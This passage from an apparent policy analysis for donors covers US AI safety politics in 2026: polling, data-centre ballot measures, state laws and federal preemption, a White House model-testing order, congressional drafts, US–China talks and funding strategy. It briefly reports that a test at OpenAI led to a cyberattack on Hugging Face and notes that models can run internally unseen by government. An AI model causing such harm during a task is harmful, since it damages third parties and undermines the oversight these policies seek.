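| A ban on systems more powerful than today's, rather than mandatory standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

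A campaign for mandatory testing therefore starts with a large majority, while supporters of the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence would have to change a great many minds. The high poll figures probably overstate the share of people who would vote in favor after hearing opponents' advertising, as polls did for background checks in Maine.

### Attention is rising faster than support

In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. Navigator Research found 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, which put AI level with crime and taxes. The share rose four points in the first eight months and ten in the next two. This acceleration looks more like a tipping point than anything else in the opinion data on AI.

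How much voters seem to care about AI depends on how the question is asked. In another AP-NORC poll that October, which let people choose several issues, 35% named AI as one of the most important to their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters for the one issue they most wanted local candidates to discuss, and fewer than 4% said AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list in October. Legislators worry about voters who would change their vote over an issue, and Pew's question probably comes closest to counting them.

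In an April survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 6% expected AI and data centres to be among voters' top three issues. That was close to what voters had told pollsters a few months earlier, so publishing the true level of concern would not have surprised Congress much. The survey is worth repeating now because voters' views have changed since.

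Attention may have risen in the autumn through contagion, with people paying attention because others did. Or people may have responded separately to the same news, like the crowd in Weber's example who all open umbrellas when it rains. An AI-driven cyberattack in July, a widely reported resignation in September and an election campaign all came shortly before or during the rise. If attention falls back in 2027 without new incidents, the second explanation will be more plausible, but donors have to decide before that evidence is available.

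### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

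These votes are weak evidence of what people think about the risks of advanced AI, because people can object to a large building nearby that uses a lot of water without having any opinion on whether AI might escape human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. In a survey earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% opposed, but that survey had a neutral option that 30% chose, so the two figures don't show a trend.

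The local campaigns resemble the one for smoke-free towns in California, since both face many low thresholds instead of one high one. But a smoking ban in one town protected the people who worked there, while a company that one town turns away can build its data centre in another, and no town can require a safety test. The opposition is also less united than the November results suggest. Labour unions helped defeat restrictions on data centres in Illinois, Colorado, Maine and Pennsylvania, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

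Anger about data centres might still make politicians braver about AI companies in general, but so far it has mostly drawn their attention to electricity prices. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that, in late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on consumers' power costs.

### State laws and the fight over preemption

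In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Republican Senator Ted Cruz championed the measure in the Senate and agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had opposed it. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the bill, with Cruz voting for removal.

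The near-unanimous Senate vote overstates support for state AI laws, because many Republicans had been ready to accept a ban on them two days earlier. Once the ban was certain to lose, senators had nothing to gain by defending it. Their shift was a small cascade, and it didn't last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

States have kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, after that state's governor weakened it in negotiations to bring it closer to California's law. In 2026 Illinois passed a bill requiring outside audits. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse)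 describes two more laws that California enacted in September 2026. One requires a state agency to designate independent bodies to assess the risks of new models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Neither requires a "kill switch", which SB 1047 would have required.

Progress in the states has therefore come in moderate steps, and an estimate that projected it forward would have been reasonably accurate. Three states are far fewer than the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a cascade, but the count matters less here than it did for women's suffrage because the biggest AI companies want to do business in California, so its rules already apply to them.

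### Sudden action by the White House

The most abrupt change of 2026 came in early June, when Trump, whose administration had resisted most AI regulation, signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to test the most advanced models before release. He had backed out of signing it at the last minute the week before, but three senior officials, including his chief of staff, revived it.

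On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

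A president can act this quickly because nobody else has to agree, and the next president can undo the action just as quickly. Outsiders can't easily judge what the system does. By September the White House had described it to a few technology companies but not to the public. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it.

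### Congress: a bill both sides disliked

Federal law would last longer. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to explain publicly how they manage "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

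The draft would also require regular audits by licensed outside bodies, which would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. It would not force companies to follow the auditors' advice, but a Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would. Transformer's editor thought the draft was the best and most serious AI safety bill yet.

In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. The federal rules would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the elections, and Republican leaders were also reportedly sceptical.

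In September, Senators Cruz, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader, negotiated a bipartisan safety bill. People close to the talks considered it the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterms, but none passed by then. Members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, cautioned that regulation might take a while. Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of other AI bills were already pending in the two chambers.

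Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard. But any bill needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to rule out heavy regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome that outcome, but the veto is a real constraint. If Democrats hold 51 to 55 Senate seats and all support a bill, they need five to nine Republican votes to end a filibuster and 12 to 16 to override a veto.

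Trump might also sign a bill restricting AI. His administration has already intervened against individual models, so he doesn't object to every restriction. But he has wanted to preempt state AI laws since 2025, and he would probably require the bill to do so.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed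 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

A dialogue on AI resembles, at best, the Vienna Convention, which gave governments an agreement to build on when the evidence about ozone worsened. Governments could build on the dialogue in the same way after a serious incident, though it has no text yet.

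A credible agreement with China might make an American law easier to pass. Trump's stated reason for not slowing AI down is that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and an agreement would weaken that argument. Voters seem less worried about the race than Trump is. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was highly important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

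### Incidents moved policy more than campaigns did

Most of the federal activity in 2026 followed events that campaigners didn't cause. The June order, which gives the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, came as companies were building such models. In July a test at OpenAI led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Senator Josh Hawley later planned an investigation. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. People involved in the Senate talks said his resignation was the main motive for them.

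Companies changed position too. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation, and its head of global affairs called for mandatory national requirements and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option of a pause. The companies may be worried about what they are building, or may prefer one national law to many state ones. DuPont had similarly mixed motives for supporting a CFC treaty.

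The timing also suggests that campaigns did not cause most of the rise in public concern about AI. The super PACs on the safety side had spent most of their money by the end of June, but AI gained far more as a public priority after August than before. Other persuasion continued, and some of its effect may have been delayed, but the incidents match the timing of the rise more closely.

Campaigns had more influence on what politicians could do once they were paying attention. The Obernolte–Trahan draft has transparency rules much like those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both of which advocates had fought for. Without state laws to displace, Republicans who wanted preemption would have had less reason to offer safety rules in exchange. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

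Frequent incidents make preparation for such windows more valuable. In the earlier example, a window had a 10% chance of opening each year, and a year's preparation was worth 2% of the law's value. Suppose AI incidents now open a window every year, but passing a law is so hard that preparation only raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%. A year's preparation is then worth 5% of the law's value, even though the campaign will usually lose.

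### AI beside ozone, tobacco and nuclear tests

| | Ozone | Tobacco | Nuclear tests | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | New chemicals sold by the same companies | Little to sell instead of cigarettes | Underground tests | Less capable models |
| Harm people could see | Antarctic hole, fear of skin cancer | Sick relatives, smoke indoors | Fallout in milk and teeth | Cyberattacks and job fears; no catastrophe |
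| Who had to change | A few chemical companies | A few large companies and many smokers | Three governments | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Verification | Measuring the air | Seeing and smelling smoke | Detecting open-air tests from abroad | Hard to see inside companies |
| From warning to law | 13 years to the Montreal Protocol | 38 years to the first full statewide smoke-free law | 9 years from Castle Bravo to the treaty | About 2.5 years from the 2023 open letter for a pause to SB 53 |

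AI is closer to tobacco than to ozone-depleting chemicals in how easily it can be replaced. But outside auditing or a modest delay would cost much less than a ban, so the ozone comparison fits those rules better.

The small number of leading companies should make agreement easier, since regulators have fewer firms to watch, but the group can grow quickly. One evaluation cited by Transformer put the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro only three to six months behind the Western frontier. Rules that cover only American companies might work for a while and then gradually matter less. An American ban on CFCs would have had a similar weakness, because Britain's ICI would have gone on selling them.

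Verification is harder than it was for open-air nuclear tests. A government can find a large data centre, but it can't tell from outside what the computers are doing. The policy analyst Dave Kasten, commenting on the June order, pointed out that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew about it.

AI is ahead only on speed, and that may not be enough. Governments agreed on the first CFC cuts 28 months after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. In August 2024, 28 months before December 2026, SB 1047 was awaiting its final votes and OpenAI had not released its first reasoning model. A law written for the AI systems of that time could easily have missed what matters now.

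### How AI policy could tip the wrong way

A weak law could block stronger ones, most clearly through preemption. Polls suggest voters dislike preemption, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found it the least popular idea it tested. But rejecting every bill that includes it also has drawbacks. The writer Anton Leicht argues that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would start building the federal institutions that AI policy needs, and that waiting for a better Congress would use up time.

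A made-up example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose state laws provide 10 units of protection this year, and states raise that by 5 units every year. A federal law would provide 18 units a year but stop states from adding any for three years. After that, states would build on the federal law, again adding 5 units every year.

| | Years 1–3 | Years 4–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 45 | 90 | 135 |
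| Federal law, preemption expires | 54 | 84 | 138 |
| Federal law, preemption renewed for three years | 54 | 54 | 108 |

The deal is worth taking only if the chance of renewal is below 10%. If protection in the first three years counts double, because companies are building the most dangerous systems now, that threshold rises to 40%. Leicht and the safety groups could therefore agree about the bill's contents and still disagree about whether to support it, if they differ on how urgent the problem is or how likely renewal is.

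The risk of a bad law also changes what a donor should fund. Suppose a federal law has a 60% chance of passing and is equally likely to be a strong version worth 100 units or a weak one that does 20 units of net harm by blocking states from acting. The law is then worth 40 units on average if it passes, so raising the chance of passage by five percentage points is worth 0.05 × 40, or 2 units. Raising the chance that the law is strong by five points is worth 0.6 × 0.05 × 120, or 3.6 units. If both cost the same, the donor should fund work to improve the bill rather than work to pass it.

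A weak compromise might resemble OpenAI's proposals. In its June blueprint, OpenAI called for a federal body to conduct mandatory evaluations of the most capable models, but said that body should not be able to "approve or block deployments". However, 80% of the public support a power to block. In the same Verasight survey, 43% thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

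Polarisation is another danger. Democrats and Republicans are only 13 points apart on wanting more regulation, but 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. If a Democratic Congress keeps passing bills that a Republican president vetoes, voters may start to treat AI as a partisan issue, and support could then stop spreading, as it did in the experiment by Ehret and colleagues.

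AI policy has not yet split along party lines. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI. Byron Donalds, then the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, disagreed with Trump about overriding state AI laws, and Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, is investigating OpenAI. A campaign that kept Republicans like these on its side might achieve more than one that won over a few more Democrats.

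Opponents will also spend more as a law gets closer, and they use other tactics too. A group tied to Leading the Future admitted running fake social media accounts, including one for an invented anti-AI activist who posted violent rhetoric. The group called them parody accounts run by an outside vendor. Such tactics could make real campaigners look dangerous while moderate legislators are deciding whether to join them. Allies can also work against each other. In the week the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation was running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

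### Whether this is the moment to give

The case for giving now is that several obstacles have weakened at once. The White House has accepted that the government should test advanced models, OpenAI has asked for mandatory rules, and a serious draft exists. A new Congress begins in January with new committee leaders and no settled position on AI. The people who write the first federal standard will probably shape later ones, as the drafters of SB 53 shaped the bill in the House. Relatively few people will do that work, so a few good advisers could have a large effect.

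Those facts suggest that funding drafting and negotiation is more valuable than funding public persuasion, since most of the public already agrees. They don't show that a law is close to passing. Nobody has published a count of likely votes for any of the leading bills, so donors can't tell how many more votes each bill needs.

One reason to think AI policy is still far from a threshold is the presidential veto. A law strong enough to slow AI development may have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029. Early work can still be useful, but a campaign that spent everything on a 2027 vote would have nothing left for 2029, when the chance could be worth more. For example, if a strong law has a 10% chance of passing in 2027 and a 40% chance in 2029, but is worth only half as much by 2029, the later chance is worth twice as much as the earlier one (20% of the law's full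 value against 10%).

Others could argue that the moment has already passed. Anthropic warned in June that AI systems able to improve themselves might arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. California does not require its independent assessors to be in place until 2028, or its register of auditors until 2029. If the most dangerous systems arrive before then, even the laws campaigners have already won will take effect too late.

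A donor's money may also matter less because so many others now want a law. If incidents and the companies' own lobbying would produce a law anyway, an extra million dollars brings it forward by a few weeks at most. The money could have more effect on the law's contents, particularly on whether regulators can block a model and whether states can set stricter rules.
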